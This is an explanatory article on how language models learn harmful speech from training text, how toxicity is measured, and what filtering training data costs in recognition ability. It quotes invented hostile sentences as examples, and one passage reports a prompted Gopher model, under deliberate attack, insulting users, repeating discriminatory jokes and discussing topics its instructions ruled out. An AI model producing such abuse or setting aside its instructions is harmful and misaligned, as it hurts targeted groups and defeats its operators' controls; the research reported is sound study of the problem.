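# Language models' understanding of harmful speech and its effect on safety

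## What does it mean for a language model to understand harmful speech?

A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict how a text continues. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models. Much of the text these models learn from comes from the web, where people insult and threaten one another, so the models also learn about harmful speech, which is language that insults, threatens or demeans people, or incites others against them.

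Researchers disagree about whether a language model's knowledge of harmful speech is good for safety. Knowledge of what hate speech looks like lets a model spot it in a comment section and tell a user what is wrong with it, but also lets the model write it. Some developers therefore try to keep such text out of the training data, while others leave it in and teach the model how to respond to it. In this dispute, "understanding" means a set of abilities that an experimenter can test, whether or not anything inside a model resembles human comprehension.

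### One hostile sentence and five responses

Suppose a model receives this invented sentence about an unnamed group: "Those people ruin every street they move into, and somebody ought to drive them out." The model can do at least five things with it.

| Task | What the model might write |
|---|---|
| Label it | Hateful. |
| Explain why it hurts | It blames a whole group for the state of a neighbourhood and tells readers that force against them would be acceptable. |
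| Quote it in a report | A leaflet in the area claimed that "those people ruin every street they move into". |
| Continue it | They finished off our road last year, and yours is next. |
| Agree with it | That's true, and more people should admit it. |

Recognition is a model's ability to tell that a text is harmful and to say why, so it includes both labelling and explaining. Even labelling the sentence takes some judgement, because it contains no slur. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hate Speech* describes definitions based on the type of words a speaker uses, and others based on the ideas conveyed, the harm done or the target's dignity. A definition based on words would probably miss the sentence, but one based on ideas would catch it. Explaining why the sentence is harmful takes more judgement, because the harm depends on the setting. If someone shouts it at a family on their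 doorstep, it is an assault on the people who hear it. If it is printed on a leaflet for the neighbours, it works as propaganda and damages the family's standing as equals where they live.

A model produces harmful speech when it writes harmful text, whether or not anyone asked for it. It endorses harmful speech when it expresses a harmful view as its own, rather than quoting, describing or analysing it. A model that writes lines for the villain of a novel produces harmful speech without endorsing it. A model can also endorse a harmful view without writing anything hostile, for example by agreeing with someone else's harmful comment. *Just Say No* (2021), a study of dialogue models, separates replies that are offensive in themselves from replies that become offensive by agreeing with an earlier comment. In the Reddit threads it examined, human replies agreed with offensive comments 41.62%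 of the time and with safe ones 12.89% of the time, perhaps because users who disagree tend to stay away.

The report repeats most of the hostile sentence but attacks nobody. Philosophers distinguish between using words and mentioning them. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Quotation* (2005), "Jim went to Paris" uses the name to talk about a man, whereas "'Jim' has three letters" mentions the name to talk about a word. The leaflet's author uses the hostile words, while the report mentions them. Words can also be used and mentioned at the same time. If a reporter writes that the mayor thinks newcomers "ruin every street", the quoted words both state the mayor's opinion and record how the mayor put it.

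The difference between using words and mentioning them matters most for counterspeech, in which people answer hateful posts. Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech*, give the example of a post that calls feminism divisive and a reply that repeats the phrase to reject it. Across 1,826 pairs of harmful statements and replies, some about hate and some about misinformation, the longest run of words that a reply shared with its target averaged 3.44 words. Online writers also often leave out quotation marks, so neither vocabulary nor punctuation is enough to tell whether a reply is using a phrase or mentioning it.

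Recent definitions of hate speech emphasize endorsement for this reason. In early experiments, *To Jev or Not?* (2026) gave moderation models a definition that exempts attacks an author quotes, reports, discusses or rejects without endorsing them, and instructs the model to judge endorsement from the whole post. *xList-Hate* (2026) breaks the judgement into a checklist with a separate question about the speaker's endorsement. By that standard, the report in the table is neither production nor endorsement. Whether classifiers treat it that way is a question for later experiments.

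### The stages of training

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. Developers cut text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and adjust the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, so that it gives a higher probability to the token that actually comes next. The probability of a whole document is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it, p(x) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · … · p(xₙ | x₁ … xₙ₋₁). Training lowers the average loss per token, −(1/n) · ln p(x). In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) trained a model of 1.4 billion parameters on a large collection of web pages and reached a loss of 2.40 on pages held back for testing, which is about the uncertainty of a choice among eleven equally likely tokens. No term in the formula distinguishes a cruel sentence from a kind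 one. If "out" often follows "drive them" in the data, the loss falls when the model gives "out" a higher probability after those words.

Pretraining produces a base model, which nobody has yet trained in how to behave. Given the first half of the hostile sentence, it writes whatever the preceding words make likely, which might be a forum rant, a line of dialogue or testimony from a trial. It draws each token partly at random, so the same opening leads to different endings on different runs. In *RealToxicityPrompts*, Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) studied five base models, from GPT-1 with 117 million parameters to GPT-3 with 175 billion. It is hard to say that a base model endorses what it writes, because no single speaker persists from one text to the next.

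Post-training shapes the model's behaviour after its initial training. Developers may fine-tune the model on example answers, which it learns to imitate, or on comparisons between two answers, which make the preferred kind more likely. Most people only use the resulting assistant, which has a fairly consistent voice and refuses some requests. Because the assistant speaks as someone in particular, it is clear what it means for it to endorse a statement. But if it declines to continue the hostile sentence, an observer cannot tell from the refusal alone whether the model has lost the ability or merely stopped showing it.

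### How researchers measure toxicity

Toxicity is a measure of harmful speech, a score that a classifier or human rater gives a text for how rude, hostile or hateful it is. For most of the past decade, the usual tool for measuring it has been Perspective API, a free service that Google's subsidiary Jigsaw has run since 2017. It scores short texts from 0 to 1. Jigsaw counts a comment as toxic if it is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable in a way likely to make people leave a discussion. This definition is broader than that of hate speech, which targets people for characteristics such as religion or ethnicity. In *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) found 241 papers that use or study the service. Researchers used it to help evaluate language models in 61 of those papers and to filter the models' training data in 29.

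A text with a toxicity score of 0.9 is more likely to be toxic than one with 0.6, but not necessarily nastier. Welbl and colleagues read the score as the classifier's confidence that the text is toxic at all, and Gehman and colleagues treat it as a calibrated probability with a cut-off at 0.5. Hartmann and colleagues dispute the calibration because Jigsaw normalised the scores on a collection that was half toxic, which is very different from real text. Suppose that a score of 0.7 is exactly right for that collection. If only one text in fifty were toxic, and the toxic and harmless texts otherwise looked the same as before, the odds that a text with this score is toxic would drop from 7 to 3 in favour to 7 to 147, a chance of just under 5%.

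RealToxicityPrompts uses these scores to test whether models produce toxic text. Gehman and colleagues scored sentences from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and drew 25,000 from each quarter of the scale, because an ordinary sample would have contained few toxic sentences. They split each sentence in two and used the first part as a prompt. The prompts average about twelve tokens, and roughly 22,000 of the 100,000 are toxic. A model writes 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens for each prompt, and Perspective API scores them.

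The benchmark reports two figures. Expected maximum toxicity is the highest toxicity score among a prompt's 25 continuations, averaged over the prompts. Toxicity probability is the share of prompts for which at least one continuation scores 0.5 or higher. Both describe a model's worst attempt out of 25, so a model with a 3% chance of toxicity on each independent attempt would still have a toxicity probability of 1 − 0.97²⁵, or about 53%.

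Testing recognition requires a different method, using labelled examples. Hartvigsen, Gabriel and colleagues (2022), in *ToxiGen*, assembled 274,186 short statements about 13 minority groups, about half labelled toxic and half benign. GPT-3 wrote all of them. The researchers showed it a handful of either toxic or benign sentences about one group, and it tended to write another like them. Some 98.2% of the statements contain no slurs or swearwords, so a classifier that relies on such words would miss most of the toxic ones. For 14,174 statements, the researchers also used a classifier during generation. At each step, they added the language model's log-probability for a word to the classifier's log-probability for the wrong label, with equal weight on each. This favoured toxic statements that the classifier scored as benign, and benign statements that it scored as toxic.

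ToxiGen labels each statement by the type of prompt that produced it, not by readers' judgments, and these labels are noisy. In one comparison, annotators checked 250 statements. With ordinary sampling, 95.2% of the statements from benign prompts were benign, but only 67.7% of those from toxic prompts were toxic. When a classifier guided generation, only 40.3% of the statements from toxic prompts were toxic. A model that disagrees with a ToxiGen label is therefore sometimes right. A separate set of 792 statements has human ratings, which are more reliable, though all three annotators agreed on only 55% of the statements.

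### What the scores miss

Perspective API scores a text without information about the speaker, the target or the conversation. It is therefore poor at detecting endorsement of harmful speech, since a reply such as "That's true, and more people should admit it" contains nothing to flag on its own. Hartmann and colleagues collect evidence that the service also misses hate that depends on background knowledge and overrates the toxicity of African-American English and reclaimed slurs. In Jigsaw's own early tests, it rated "I am a gay man" as toxic. Scores also vary by language. An abusive word in Hindi received 0.10, and the same insult in English received 0.97. Nogara, Pierri and colleagues found in *Toxic Bias* that the service rates German text as more toxic.

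Jigsaw also retrained the classifier without version numbers. When other researchers rescored RealToxicityPrompts with a later version, about 10,000 prompts moved from toxic to non-toxic and 232 moved the other way, so toxicity scores from different years cannot safely be compared. They will soon be impossible to reproduce as well, since Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* sets December 31, 2026 as the service's last day. Hartmann and colleagues also worry that when an experiment uses the same classifier to filter the training text and to grade the finished model, the classifier's mistakes in both steps go unnoticed.

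Welbl and colleagues compared Perspective API's toxicity scores with human judgement. They made several less toxic versions of their model by filtering the training data, discarding toxic outputs, adjusting the model's internal state as it generated text, or combining these methods. At least three raters judged each of 300 samples per version. Average human ratings fell along with the automatic scores, so the reduction in toxicity was real. But among continuations that scored above 0.75, raters found far fewer toxic ones than the scores implied. This gap grew with stronger detoxification, until most of the high-scoring samples were false positives.

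This is probably partly because, as truly toxic outputs become rarer, the classifier's mistakes make up a larger share of what it flags. The word "gay" appeared in 4.1% of the standard model's flagged outputs and in 30.2% of those from the most heavily filtered model.

Human ratings are a better standard, but not an exact one. The instructions in this study told raters to judge only the continuation, using the prompt as context. For example, praise for the folk songs of the Aberwakans, an invented people, is not toxic even if the prompt insults them. The words "in nice houses" are toxic if they complete a sentence about what poor people don't deserve. Raters still found it unclear whether to count rudeness about Nazis or toxic text quoted in order to disagree with it. Their agreement was only fair, at 0.48 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

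### Three hypotheses

With these measures, researchers can test three ideas about what knowledge of harmful speech does to a model.

One view is that understanding harmful speech helps a model avoid it, because a model can only avoid what it can identify. A model that has read hateful text should therefore recognise it better and, after suitable post-training, produce and endorse less of it than a model that has never seen any.

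The opposite view is that understanding harmful speech makes a model less safe. A model learns phrases, arguments and voices from toxic training text, and is then more likely to use them, whether by accident, at a user's request or after fine-tuning on bad examples. On this view, it may be worth losing some ability to recognize harmful speech so that the model has less of this material to draw on.

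The remaining hypothesis is that a model's ability to recognize harmful speech is separable from its ability to produce it. If the two depend at least partly on different mechanisms inside the model, developers could weaken production and leave recognition intact. Testing this requires examining not only the model's output but also its activations, the numbers it computes as it processes and generates text. Researchers can examine activations with probes and alter them by steering.

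More than one of these hypotheses could be true. Toxic training text might make a base model worse but improve the assistant built from it. A drop in toxicity scores is not enough to show which hypotheses hold, because the scores would also fall if the model had lost the ability to recognise harm along with the tendency to produce it.

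## How do models learn harmful speech from ordinary training text?

Language models learn about insults and threats while learning to predict text, rather than as a separate subject. Pretraining trains a model to accurately predict whatever people wrote, and a model can predict a hostile exchange more accurately if it can follow the hostility.

### Predicting the next line of a hostile thread

In an invented thread on a neighbourhood forum, Dana complains that families from abroad have ruined the street. Sami, who belongs to one of those families, replies that his children were born there. Dana answers, "Nobody asked you. Go back to where you came from." Another user writes, "That's racist", and a moderator closes the thread.

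Some of these words are easy to predict. Any model trained on enough English can usually predict "came" after "back to where you". Other predictions depend on the whole exchange. To predict contempt from Dana rather than an apology, a model has to track who has been attacking whom. Insults vary with the target, so to predict which one Dana might choose, it has to use the fact that the target is a foreigner. It also has to identify the register, because a newspaper columnist with the same opinion would use longer sentences and a court reporter would put Dana's words in quotation marks. To predict "racist" after "That's", it has to recognize that Dana's reply attacks people for their origin, even though the reply contains no slur.

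The training loss measures the benefit of using the earlier posts. Suppose a model that ignores them gives "racist" a probability of 1%, and one that takes them into account gives it 20%. The loss on that token is −ln 0.01, or 4.6, for the first model and −ln 0.2, or 1.6, for the second. Over billions of tokens, training adjusts the parameters to achieve such reductions in loss where they are possible often enough.

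Dana's words therefore affect the model in two ways. Training the model to predict them makes it more likely to write such words in similar settings (production). Training it to predict the tokens that follow makes it represent Dana's words in a way that helps predict the reaction, which is a large part of recognition. Standard pretraining applies the same loss to every token, so one document teaches both. *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data* (Wang, Finlayson and colleagues, 2025) describes the two abilities as entangled in the training objective.

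The researchers also tested how toxic training text affects a model's ability to recognise toxicity and its tendency to produce it. They took OLMo 1B, an open model whose developers had filtered its training text strictly for toxicity, and reran the last four billion tokens of its pretraining, mixing in about 212 million tokens of Reddit documents that had all failed the toxicity filter. One version of the model learned from everything in these documents in the usual way, and another learned only from the sentences that a classifier scored as non-toxic. The researchers measured recognition with a probe trained to separate toxic from harmless comments, and production by scoring the models' continuations of 2,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts. The version that learned from the toxic sentences recognised toxicity better than the original OLMo and produced significantly more of it.

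For the version trained only on the non-toxic sentences, perplexity (a measure of uncertainty about the next token) on unseen, harmless Reddit posts fell from 18.8 to 17.2. But its recognition of toxicity did not improve, so familiarity with how people write on Reddit was not enough. In another version, the researchers kept the toxic words as context but removed them from the loss, so the model was never trained to produce them. It recognised toxicity better than the model trained in the usual way, without the rise in toxic output. This fits the idea that models learn to recognise toxicity by predicting the text that follows hostile words. However, the model is small by current standards, and the toxic text came only at the end of its training. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025), which also used OLMo 1B, found that toxicity detection improved steadily as the share of posts from the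 forum 4chan grew.

Models learn the social habits in online threads as well as the vocabulary. In *Just Say No*, Reddit users agreed with offensive comments far more often than with safe ones. The Next Web (2021), a technology news site, reported that DialoGPT and GPT-3 also agreed nearly twice as often with offensive comments.

### How much toxic text is in the training data?

GPT-2's training text came from about eight million web pages that Reddit users had linked to. Gehman and colleagues found that 4.3% of these documents, or roughly 340,000, scored 0.5 or more for toxicity on Perspective API. In OpenWebText, an open imitation of the same collection, the share was 2.1%. It is odd that GPT-2's share was higher, because OpenAI had excluded a list of sexually explicit and offensive Reddit communities from its version.

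Selecting pages by their popularity on Reddit does little to keep out harmful text. OpenWebText accepted any link whose post had a score of at least three, which a post in a hateful community can easily get from its members. At least 3% of the collection, or 212,000 documents, came from links on communities that Reddit had banned or quarantined (restricted access to). GPT-2's own training text includes at least 40,000 documents shared on r/The_Donald, a quarantined forum for supporters of Donald Trump, and 4,000 from the banned r/WhiteRights. News sites rated poorly for factual reliability also had a higher share of toxic pages than reliable ones.

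Later developers drew more heavily on Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. In *What's in the Box?*, Luccioni and Viviano (2021) ran three hate-speech detectors over 5.8 million of its pages. The detectors flagged 4.02%, 5.24% and 6.38% of the pages. They disagreed considerably about which pages were hateful, though their totals were similar. One detector, a word list, mostly caught slurs, while one of the trained classifiers also caught debates about racial supremacy.

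The two researchers then tried a common method of cleaning web text, which keeps pages that resemble Wikipedia in style. It worked well against pornography. Pages with at least three sexual terms made up 3.11% of the low-quality third of the sample and only 0.42% of the high-quality third. The method did very little against hate speech, which is often well written. One detector flagged 5.77% of the high-quality pages and 5.66% of the low-quality ones.

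A more recent study, *Towards Safer Pretraining* (Mendu, Yenala and colleagues, 2025), separates pages that promote harm from pages that discuss it. The researchers had GPT-4o label three million pages from Common Crawl and two cleaned collections, C4 and FineWeb. Depending on the collection, 2.1% to 4.1% of pages were toxic, and 3.4% to 10.6% were "topical", such as news reports about violence or advice on resisting extremism. The toxic class is much broader than harmful speech, since it includes pornography, misinformation, drug sales and encouragement of self-harm. This probably explains why the toxic share of C4 is at least 2.1% in this study, while Welbl and colleagues put it at 0.6% using Perspective API. The labels are least reliable for hate. On pages that experts had checked, GPT-4o correctly identified 61% of the hateful and violent ones, and 73% of the pages it flagged as such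 were actually toxic. Many of the errors involved pages that only report someone else's hateful statement.

The topical pages probably matter as much as the toxic ones for learning to recognize harmful speech. A forum rant shows a model what an attack looks like, but an article that quotes the rant and calls it racist also links the example to the word "racist". No experiment in these studies isolates that effect.

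### When does recognition appear?

Researchers say that a model represents a concept or relation linearly if a simple operation on the model's activations, such as multiplying them by a fixed matrix, captures it. Many probes and steering methods depend on these representations. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (Merullo, Smith and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two terms have to occur together in the training text before a linear representation forms.

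They studied two dozen factual relations, such as the one between musicians and their instruments. For each relation, they looked for a matrix W and a vector b that turn the activations for a subject, s, into those for its object, o, so that o ≈ Ws + b. They then tested whether they could use this formula to edit the model's answers, for example to change Miles Davis's instrument from the trumpet to the guitar. Edits succeeded more than 90% of the time once the pairs in a relation had occurred together in the training data about 1,000 times on average for OLMo-7B, 2,000 times for GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters, and 4,000 times for OLMo-1B. Whether those occurrences came early or late in training made no difference.

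Merullo and colleagues did not test harmful speech, and they left out non-factual relations because these are hard to count. If something similar holds for insults, the common ones would easily pass the threshold in a collection with hundreds of thousands of toxic documents, while a new code word for a minority might not. But a model may have learned a concept even when a linear method fails to find it. OLMo-7B named the right constellation for 84% of stars, although each star and its constellation had occurred together only about 21 times on average and edits succeeded just 44% of the time.

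Masud, Khan and colleagues (2024) tracked how well a model recognized hate speech during training in *Probing Critical Learning Dynamics of PLMs for Hate Speech Detection*. They used 84 saved versions of RoBERTa, a model that learns to fill in missing words using the text on both sides, with one version for each pass through the training data. They froze each version, trained a small classifier on top of it and tested the pair on seven collections of hateful and harmless posts. Performance peaked early, mostly at the second version, and then fell quickly, although they had expected it to climb and then level off.

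The size of the drop varied a lot. With the simplest classifier, the score on one collection of tweets fell from 0.75 out of 1 at the second version to 0.55 at the third, while on ToxiGen it fell only from 0.73 to 0.72. When the researchers varied the classifier's learning rate, the second version beat the third in 32 of 42 comparisons. Masud and colleagues suggest that a model that has not yet fully absorbed the grammar of books and Wikipedia is better suited to the untidy language of hateful posts.

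This is weaker evidence about chatbots than it first seems. RoBERTa does not generate text from left to right, and it had already trained on the whole collection twice at the "early" stage, so "early" does not mean after a small amount of text. The experiment also measured how easily a small classifier could use the model's activations. Versions of RoBERTa from later in training might contain the same information in a form that such a classifier cannot easily use.

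### Asking a model whether its own output is toxic

A base model can also judge toxicity in words, with no classifier on top. Schick, Udupa and Schütze (2021), in *Self-Diagnosis and Self-Debiasing*, put a generated sentence in quotation marks and followed it with a question, such as whether the text contains a threat. They then compared the probabilities that the model gave to "Yes" and "No" as the next word:

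p(threat | text) = p(Yes) / (p(Yes) + p(No))

The researchers asked the models about six attributes, including toxicity, threats and attacks on identity. For each attribute they used 20,000 sentences written by GPT-2, the 10,000 most likely to have it and the 10,000 least likely, according to Perspective API. The smallest GPT-2, with 117 million parameters, did no better than chance on any attribute. The largest, with 1.5 billion, was right 72.7% of the time on average, and an 11-billion-parameter T5 model reached 87.3%. When the question said only "toxic language", without the definition, the smaller models also did no better than chance, but the larger ones still did reasonably well.

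These scores probably overstate the models' ability, because Perspective API supplied the labels and the test left out borderline sentences. T5 also judged GPT-2's writing rather than its own. Still, the large models had received no labelled examples and no training in moderation, so they must have learned what a threat is from pretraining.

Schick and colleagues then used this knowledge to make GPT-2 less toxic. Their method compares the model's ordinary prediction for the next word with its prediction after a line that labels the following text as containing, for example, a threat. If the label makes a word more likely, the method lowers that word's probability in proportion to the increase. On 100 prompts that tend to draw out toxic text, human raters judged 39% of GPT-2's ordinary continuations toxic, compared with 19.7% of those generated with the method at its strongest setting.

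The method also helped RoBERTa more than it helped BERT, an older model trained only on books and Wikipedia. On a test of social stereotypes, RoBERTa started out more biased and improved by 6.7 percentage points, compared with 3.7 and 3.3 for two sizes of BERT. Schick and colleagues suspect that RoBERTa gained more because it was trained on more biased text and could recognise bias better. They did not test this explanation, and the models differ in other ways.

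### What changes as models grow

DeepMind's *Scaling Language Models* (2021) compared models from the Gopher family, which range from 44 million to 280 billion parameters. All were trained on the same data for the same number of tokens, so differences between them come from size.

Larger models were better at recognising toxic comments. The researchers showed each model up to 20 labelled comments and asked it to classify new ones. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen toxic comment gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. Small models had AUCs around 0.5, which is no better than guessing, or lower. The largest reached about 0.76, well below classifiers built for the purpose, and its judgements were biased against some social groups.

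Without a prompt, Gopher models of every size wrote little toxic text, and slightly less than their training data contained. With a toxic prompt, larger models gave more toxic continuations, though the increase levelled off at about 7 billion parameters. Larger models were better at matching the tone of the preceding text, whether or not it was toxic. The researchers note that this tendency may be useful in a model that has to detect toxicity but a problem in other uses.

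The same sensitivity to context can also reduce toxicity. When the researchers first gave the model a description of a respectful, polite and inclusive assistant, toxicity no longer rose with model size, and for most prompts it fell slightly. However, a description is a weak safeguard. Under deliberate attack, the prompted Gopher insulted users and repeated discriminatory jokes. Occasionally it mentioned that its instructions ruled out a topic and then discussed it anyway.

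### Harmless openings, toxic continuations

The best-known measurements of toxic output from base models date from 2020, when Gehman and colleagues tested five models with RealToxicityPrompts. They sampled 25 continuations of each prompt. Depending on the model, at least one continuation was toxic for 82% to 90% of toxic prompts and for 44% to 60% of harmless ones. For harmless prompts, the most toxic of the 25 continuations scored between 0.49 and 0.58 on average (the "expected maximum toxicity"), which is near the cut-off for counting as toxic.

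Without a prompt, each model could be expected to produce text that scored above 0.5 within 100 attempts, and most passed 0.9 within 1,000.

The harmless prompts that reliably led models to produce toxic text often ended with an opening quotation mark or an unfinished phrase such as "full of". This makes sense because a model that predicts text will follow an opening quotation mark with a speaker's words, and on the web that speaker may well be angry. One of the five models, CTRL, can imitate a chosen source. When the researchers set it to imitate Wikipedia, it wrote much less toxic text without a prompt, but it still produced toxic text at least once for 44% of harmless prompts from the wider web.

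The training data affects these figures, though perhaps less than one might expect. When Gehman and colleagues further pretrained GPT-2 on toxic documents alone, the share of harmless prompts with at least one toxic continuation rose from 48% to 77%. Welbl and colleagues trained a model on C4, where the share of toxic documents is about a seventh of that in GPT-2's training text. Without a prompt, their model had a 16% chance of producing at least one toxic text in 25, compared with 33% for GPT-2. With harmless prompts, the figures were closer, at 44% and 48%. The comparison is rough because the two models also differ in size and design, but a small amount of toxic training text seems to be enough for a model to continue a suggestive prompt with toxic text.

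The models in those experiments are now outdated. *Characterising Toxicity in Generative Large Language Models* (Zhang, Mash'Al and Wu, January 2026) reports measurements of seven open models that companies and research groups released between 2022 and 2024. Some are base models, and others are "instruct" versions that have also gone through post-training.

| Model | Results published | Harmless prompts | Toxic prompts |
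|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2020 | 48% | 88% |
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 50% | 87% |
| Gemma 7B, base | 2026 | 20.9% | 98.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 2026 | 20.3% | 98.8% |
| Mistral 7B, base | 2026 | 21.7% | 99.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, instruct | 2026 | 2.6% | 62.8% |
| Mistral 7B, instruct | 2026 | 4.7% | 79.3% |

The rows from different years are not directly comparable. Zhang and colleagues used a different set of prompts, and they describe their percentage as an average toxicity score. But Llama 3.1's average on toxic prompts would then be 0.99, higher than its expected maximum of 0.84. The percentage is more likely to be a share of prompts, as in 2020. Comparisons within the 2026 results are safer. The base models still responded toxically to almost every toxic prompt. Post-training cut toxic responses to harmless prompts to a fraction of the base models' rate, but the instruct models responded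 toxically to well over half of the toxic prompts.

In a May 2026 replication, *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models*, Surana, Rathod and Kurra Satishkumar ran the smallest GPT-2, the same model Gehman and colleagues had tested, on part of RealToxicityPrompts. Only 4.2% of its continuations scored above 0.5 for toxicity. This is not evidence of improvement, because Surana and colleagues generated one continuation per prompt instead of 25. If every harmless prompt carried the same independent risk, a 2.6% chance of toxicity per continuation would be enough to give 48% of prompts at least one toxic result in 25 attempts. Some prompts are riskier than others, so the true average must be higher than 2.6%, and 4.2% is roughly what the 2020 results would predict.

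## What is lost when toxic text is filtered out of training data?

Models learn abuse from their training text, so an obvious remedy is to remove the abuse before training. A toxicity filter uses a rule or a classifier to discard toxic documents. Filtering may remove examples that help models recognize abuse, and it may also discard harmless text.

### Web addresses, word lists and classifiers

Developers mostly use three kinds of filter, as Arnett, Jones and colleagues (2024) explain in *Toxicity of the Commons*. The simplest removes every page from the sites on a blocklist. Meta used this kind for Llama 3. It can remove a lot of pornography, but it does little about insults in the comments of an ordinary news site.

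Word-list filtering removes any document that contains a forbidden word. The C4 dataset was filtered with the "List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, and Otherwise Bad Words", which circulates freely online. This method ignores context, so it removes an essay about a slur as well as a rant that uses it. In one collection of historical newspapers, Arnett and colleagues found many instances of "bitch", all referring to a female dog or another animal. Word-list filtering also misses hostile sentences that contain none of the listed words.

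A classifier scores each text as a whole, and the developer discards everything above a chosen threshold. This kind of filter can catch hostility without slurs, but it makes mistakes on text unlike its training examples. When Arnett and colleagues tried a classifier built for the modern web on old books and newspapers, it gave higher scores to passages with many capital letters and reacted to words such as "fear" and "army".

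### Less abuse in, less abuse out

The argument for filtering is that a model trained on less abusive text produces less of it. Welbl and colleagues tested this by training their 1.4-billion-parameter model on versions of C4 filtered at three strengths, using Perspective API scores. They also tried filtering the model's output without changing the training data. The model generated up to four continuations, stopping when a separate classifier rated one as almost certainly harmless. If none met that standard, it returned the least toxic one.

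| Method | Documents kept | Harmless prompts with a toxic continuation | Toxic prompts with a toxic continuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 100% | 44% | 87% |
| Remove training text above 0.2 | 85% | 28% | 63% |
| Remove training text above 0.1 | 57% | 20% | 56% |
| Remove training text above 0.05 | 22% | 17% | 41% |
| Filter the output only | 100% | 5% | 31% |

The percentages for prompts are the share that produced at least one toxic continuation in 25. Each step of training-data filtering lowered them, so the basic claim holds. But the output filter did better than the strictest training filter, and it removed none of the model's knowledge. The main argument for filtering the training data anyway is that users of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, can leave out an output filter. For this reason, Arnett and colleagues want safety work on such models to begin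 with the data.

The strictest filter made the model worse at predicting text, especially toxic text. Its loss rose by 0.17 on the least toxic test documents and by 0.9 on the most toxic, which multiplies perplexity by about 1.2 and 2.5 respectively. Overall, it predicted text about as well as a model trained on unfiltered data with less than a third as many parameters. Its accuracy on LAMBADA, a test of guessing the last word of a passage, fell from 50.1% to 34.9%.

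Filtering also made the model worse at recognizing toxic text, though the effect was smaller. Welbl and colleagues trained a small toxicity classifier on the model's activations, and its F1 score fell from 0.78 to 0.73. F1 combines the share of toxic texts a classifier catches with the share of its flags that are correct.

Much of this damage probably has little to do with toxicity. Only 0.6% of C4 documents score 0.5 or more, the usual cut-off for toxicity, yet the strictest filter removed 78% of the collection. Fewer than 1% of the documents it removed were toxic by that measure.

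### What filtering does to recognition

*A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (Longpre, Yauney and colleagues, 2023) measured the trade-off between recognizing toxic text and not producing it more fully. The researchers pretrained 28 models of 1.5 billion parameters to study several choices about training data. For the toxicity experiments, they used C4 and the Pile, a collection of 22 sources including books, research papers and computer code. They removed documents with Perspective API scores above 0.95, 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 or 0.3, and also tried the word list from the original C4. On C4 alone, they added an inverse filter, which removes the *least* toxic documents, those scoring below 0.06.

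They tested recognition by fine-tuning each model on labelled examples and measuring its AUC on four test sets. One came from Social Bias Frames, which covers offensive stereotypes, one from ToxiGen, and two from successive rounds of DynaHate, a collection of hateful text designed to be hard for classifiers. They tested production without fine-tuning, using RealToxicityPrompts and prompts about gender, race and religion. They also tested the models on about 30 question-answering datasets, most of which have nothing to do with toxicity.

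These are the results for C4. Changes are relative to the model trained on the full collection.

| Text removed | Data kept | Recognition | Harmless prompts with a toxic continuation | Toxic prompts with a toxic continuation | Question answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score below 0.06 (inverse filter) | 92% | +1.4% | 49.6% | 87.8% | +1.7% |
| None | 100% | 0 | 41.8% | 84.6% | 0 |
| Score above 0.95 | 98% | −0.7% | 41.9% | 84.3% | +0.2% |
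| Score above 0.9 | 95% | −0.9% | 40.3% | 81.1% | −0.7% |
| Score above 0.7 | 86% | −1.6% | 34.8% | 71.3% | −1.2% |
| Score above 0.5 | 76% | −1.8% | 30.0% | 65.2% | −2.0% |
| Score above 0.3 | 61% | −5.2% | 19.8% | 55.0% | −2.7% |
| Any word on the list | 79% | −1.8% | 31.8% | 74.7% | Not reported |

Filtering reduced models' production of toxic text much more than their ability to recognize it. The strictest filter cut toxic output by 52.1%, averaged over the three tests of production, and recognition by 5.2%. On the Pile, the drops were smaller, at 31.1% and 2.7%. The word list lowered recognition as much as the classifier at 0.5 did, but reduced toxic output less.

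The 5.2% loss came mainly from difficult cases. On ToxiGen, the strictest filter lowered the AUC only from 91.1 to 90.2. On the later DynaHate round, it lowered the AUC from 84.2 to 75.6, so the model rated a harmless text as more toxic than a hateful one in about 24 of 100 pairs instead of 16.

The inverse filter gave the best recognition on all four sets and improved question answering, but it also led to more toxic output, particularly after harmless prompts. Longpre and colleagues think this trade-off is worthwhile because developers can reduce toxic output later, through post-training or by controlling what the model writes. They therefore advise protecting recognition during pretraining. The inverse filter raises the share of toxic text only by removing harmless text, whereas other researchers have added toxic text on purpose.

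Estimates of how much of C4 is toxic differ widely between the two studies. Longpre and colleagues removed 24% of the data with a toxicity threshold of 0.5, but Welbl and colleagues found that only 0.6% of documents score that high. This is probably partly because Longpre and colleagues started from a version of C4 that hadn't been filtered with the word list, which by itself removes 21% of the data. Toxic documents in their version were also 2.5 times as long as average.

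### How far the results can be trusted

The filtered models might have been worse simply because they were trained on fewer distinct documents, a possibility Longpre and colleagues raise for question answering. Their experiments with quality filters, which remove text that does not resemble sources such as Wikipedia and books, suggest that this does not fully explain the decline. The strictest quality filter discarded more than half of C4, yet recognition rose by 1.8% and question answering by 0.7%, so which documents a filter removes seems to matter more than how many.

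Toxicity filters also remove some good writing. In both collections, documents with high toxicity scores had higher quality scores than those with low toxicity. Books help explain this, since they are well edited but often contain swearing, violence and sex. When Longpre and colleagues left books out of the Pile, toxic output fell by 6.2%, recognition of toxic text by 1.3% and question answering by 2.7%. Filtering for quality had the side effect of raising toxic output by 7% to 11%.

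Longpre and colleagues tested recognition after fine-tuning, so their results may understate the loss. Training on thousands of labelled examples can compensate for some of what was missing from a model's pretraining data. A chatbot that has to recognize an insult in the middle of a conversation gets no such training. The researchers suspect that their results would carry over to models without fine-tuning, but they did not check.

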